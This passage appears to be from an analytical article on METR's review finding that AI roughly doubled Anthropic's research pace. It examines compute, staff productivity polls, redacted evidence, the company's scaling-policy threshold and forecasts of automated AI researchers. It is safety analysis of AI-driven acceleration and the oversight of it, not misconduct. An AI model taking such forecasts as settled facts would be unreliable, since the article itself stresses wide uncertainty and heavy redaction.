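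If the interval describes a skewed bell curve around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. That calculation covers only the random scatter of the scores around one pair of lines, and the analyst's choices matter at least as much. A ratio of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain, while a ratio of 2.9 would mean Anthropic had made nearly three years' worth of progress in one.

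Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the estimate of 1.4x with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9x an overestimate. If the recent pace is right and the true ratio is 1.4x, the old pace was about 36% faster than measured. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make their scores a poor standard for judging its progress. Private tasks that no developer has trained on could help decide between these explanations.

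METR's overall judgment of about 2x also draws on nonpublic evidence. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear standard of success.

### One jump or a new trend

Before METR's report, the evidence from released models could be explained by a one-time jump, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. Claude Mythos was well above the earlier trend line, but the pace could have been the same before and after it.

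A one-time jump and a lasting faster trend can produce the same total gain over a year. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 13 points a year, close to the company's earlier pace on Epoch AI's public index. If they jump 12 points in spring 2026 and otherwise progress at the old pace, they gain 25 points in the year, which is 1.9 times the old pace. A steady new trend of 25 points a year gives the same total. The two cases differ only in the models that come after the jump, which gain about 1.1 points a month if the jump was a single event and about 2.1 if there is a new trend. The difference is 2 points after two months, which is easy to miss, and 6 points after six months, which is nearly half a year of progress at the old pace.

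The Indian Express reports that METR saw results for three unreleased Anthropic models from this period, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. 80,000 Hours says all three are better than any model the public has seen. thezvi argues that a single jump at Mythos no longer fits once these models are added to the chart.

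At an old pace of 13 points a year, the rise in the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x adds only 2.6 points over twelve months, far less than the width of the interval. The new models matter more for continuing the steep line after Mythos than for making it slightly steeper.

Three models in about four months is still a small sample, and all three may benefit from the same lucky discovery. A series that mixes released and internal models also needs a single rule for dating them. Suppose a company releases each model three months after training ends, and an analyst dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training. Fifteen months of development between an old model and a new one would then appear to have taken twelve, a false speed-up of 25%.

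METR also had the score of an unreleased model from 2022. This early score helps to estimate the old slope, but only if Anthropic's progress was fairly steady from then until October 2025.

### Why faster growth in compute cannot explain it

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but steady growth in compute doesn't make progress accelerate.

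Compute could have produced the acceleration only if it had started growing much faster. Suppose that training compute used to grow fourfold a year, and that compute and better software each accounted for half of the index's gains. For compute alone to make the index rise 1.9 times as fast, it would have to grow nearly fiftyfold a year. METR had figures for Anthropic's training compute in each area, where such a change would have been obvious, and this ruled compute out. Software progress must therefore have sped up even more than the index did, to about 2.8 times its old pace on the same assumptions.

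METR's statement covers compute for training runs. A lab can also give its researchers more chips for experiments, which may help them find improvements faster without making any final training run larger. Ruling out this explanation for faster progress requires separate records of experimental compute and an estimate of how much it helps.

### How METR reached 80 per cent

METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number. The public part consists largely of ruling out other causes. 80,000 Hours writes that a hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long.

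This argument is stronger against a single breakthrough than against growth in hiring or spending on data. A breakthrough raises the scores once, so it cannot keep a line steep for a year unless others follow. Hiring and spending on data can keep growing, and METR had headcount records and training-efficiency data to check them.

METR learned from the interviews that researchers mostly use the models as assistants and still direct the work. The models cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

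The 80% figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, so we can use it to estimate how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7x. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the same figure from METR's estimates. The next table applies the 80% share across METR's range.

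| Current pace, compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x | 1.18x | 1.6x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x |

If AI was already helping a little before October 2025, its full effect is somewhat larger than the last column shows.

METR believes that AI's contribution has grown over the year and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace stayed at 1.9x throughout while AI's share of the increase rose from, for example, 20% to 80%, the contribution of other causes must have shrunk from 0.72 times the old pace to 0.18, exactly offsetting the growth in AI's contribution. That could happen if a one-off gain, such as a better training method, was fading while the AI tools improved, but the exact offset would be a coincidence. Alternatively, the pace itself rose during the year, and a single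 straight line drawn from October 2025 averages a slower start with a faster finish. In that case, the pace in October 2026 was above the average for the year. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which fits this second explanation.

### Staff estimates of 12x

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, staff had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into them, Infobae reports, and a productivity gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

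By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a true 12x uplift for every researcher would speed up research by a factor of 12^0.55, or about 3.9, with compute unchanged. METR's central figures imply a smaller speedup. If we again assume that compute supplied half of the old gains and has kept growing at the same rate, software progress is 3 times as fast as before. It would be 1.4 times as fast without AI, so AI has sped it up by a factor of about 2.1. By Greenblatt's rule, that takes an uplift of about 4x.

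Redwood Research made a similar correction in April, when Anthropic's staff had estimated 4x for Mythos Preview. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped the company as much as having its staff work about 1.55 times as fast would. If staff overstated the benefit in the same proportion in October, the 12x estimate falls to about 4.7x. The two corrected figures agree more closely than their rough assumptions justify, but both show that METR could accept a doubling of pace without believing the polls.

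METR counted the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. This is weak evidence, because people who overstate their gains by an unknown amount could give the same answers whether AI had sped up the company by 1.3x or 3x. The rise from about 6x to 12x is slightly more informative. It suggests that the newest models helped noticeably more than Mythos 5, unless different people answered or the new model's early users were those whose work it suited best.

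### Easily checked tasks and a slow baseline

METR warns that it may be overstating the acceleration. AECI measures performance on tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In an Associated Press story carried by NewsBreak, METR contrasts these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, so a company that relies more heavily on it will improve faster on benchmarks than in the rest of its work.

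Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader case against benchmark trends. It cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and that the real tasks AI can complete are much shorter than the trends imply. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time-horizon chart predicted. This is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what a model can do in ordinary research, but weaker evidence about acceleration, since real ability can accelerate and still fall short of an aggressive forecast. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

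Revenue, as a check from outside the laboratory, can mislead in a different way. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total sped up partly because the faster-growing company became a larger share of it. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5x a year while the other grows 10x, the total grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third, although neither company's growth has accelerated.

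The other main worry is that the baseline is too low. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year before autumn 2025, while the industry's best score has risen by about 14.5 points a year since 2024. If AECI has the same scale, 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace is about 1.7 times the industry's, so most of the acceleration remains even against the faster baseline.

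METR's estimate may also be too low. METR notes that growth rates have risen recently, that automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, and that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The benchmarks behind the index are also increasingly saturated.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. METR's published table of evidence shows that Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

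Without the algorithmic progress estimates, measuring software progress is much harder, because they could have shown whether the compute needed for a fixed result was falling faster and when the change began. A reader instead has to start from AECI and guess how much of each gain came from software.

METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more damaging, because a second group of experts could most easily reach a different conclusion when the evidence is ambiguous. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

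Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding for the company, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He adds that Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons.

His argument is reasonable for the methods that produced the gains. It is less convincing for a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because a rival could learn from that figure that faster progress is possible, but not how to achieve it. Anthropic may have feared that rivals could work out its methods by combining several such figures, but it has not explained how this applies to individual redactions.

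thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions, but thinks the report was worth having even at that price. He recommends that Congress ask to see the complete version and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a shorter review of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, even though Anthropic had said they had not.

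*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report, which differed in tone. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

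METR's complaint is fair. Readers of the public version could not have known that Anthropic's own estimate, 1.97, was so close to the threshold of 2. The gap is 1.5%, while the uncertainty in such estimates is tens of per cent.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than METR's official review. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She also cited Anthropic's filing before its planned share sale, in which the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

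Her reading is strongest when the current pace is compared with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, because METR's central estimate for that comparison is a factor of two. The policy also compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the current pace is only 1.7 times what it would be without AI. For that ratio to reach two with the same AI share, the pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one.

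The policy also counts an expected doubling, so growing help from AI could put Anthropic over the threshold before both measured ratios reach two.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against the policy, and new safety and security steps. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he shares the final decision on whether the company has crossed the policy's threshold.

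### What forecasters made of it

METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Forecasters still considered the conclusion important, because a speed-up without bottlenecks could cause further speed-ups.

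Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, whose leaders wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They calculate that a 1.7x speed-up from AI puts Anthropic five months ahead of that scenario. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

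Such forecasts depend heavily on whether the pace keeps rising. Suppose that a lab now makes two years' worth of progress in a year, and that its pace doubles each time it completes another two years' worth. The next stretch takes twelve months, the following one six, then three, and the whole infinite series takes two years. If the pace instead rises by 40% each time, the series takes three and a half years. METR's interval cannot distinguish between these cases, because a steeper line shows how fast progress is now but gives little evidence of how much the next gain will raise the pace.

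In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He asks whether anyone's forecast should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's chart. He thinks people should have changed their views earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months.

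Tom Davidson, who proposed the alarm at twice the old pace, now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did before (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He has changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. A recent rise in model ability brought a large rise in useful research labour, which strengthens the first part of the feedback loop. The doubling is also evidence against the view of economists who thought that a shortage of experimental compute would stop faster researchers from speeding up progress at all. It doesn't rule out a shortage that begins to matter later, or improvements that work only in ever larger models.

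Davidson also thinks reinforcement learning caused part of the recent speed-up by making progress easier to achieve for the same research effort. If METR's 80% is too high and AI's labour explains less of the acceleration, something else must explain more of it, most likely that research effort now yields larger gains than before. Those higher returns would themselves strengthen the feedback loop.
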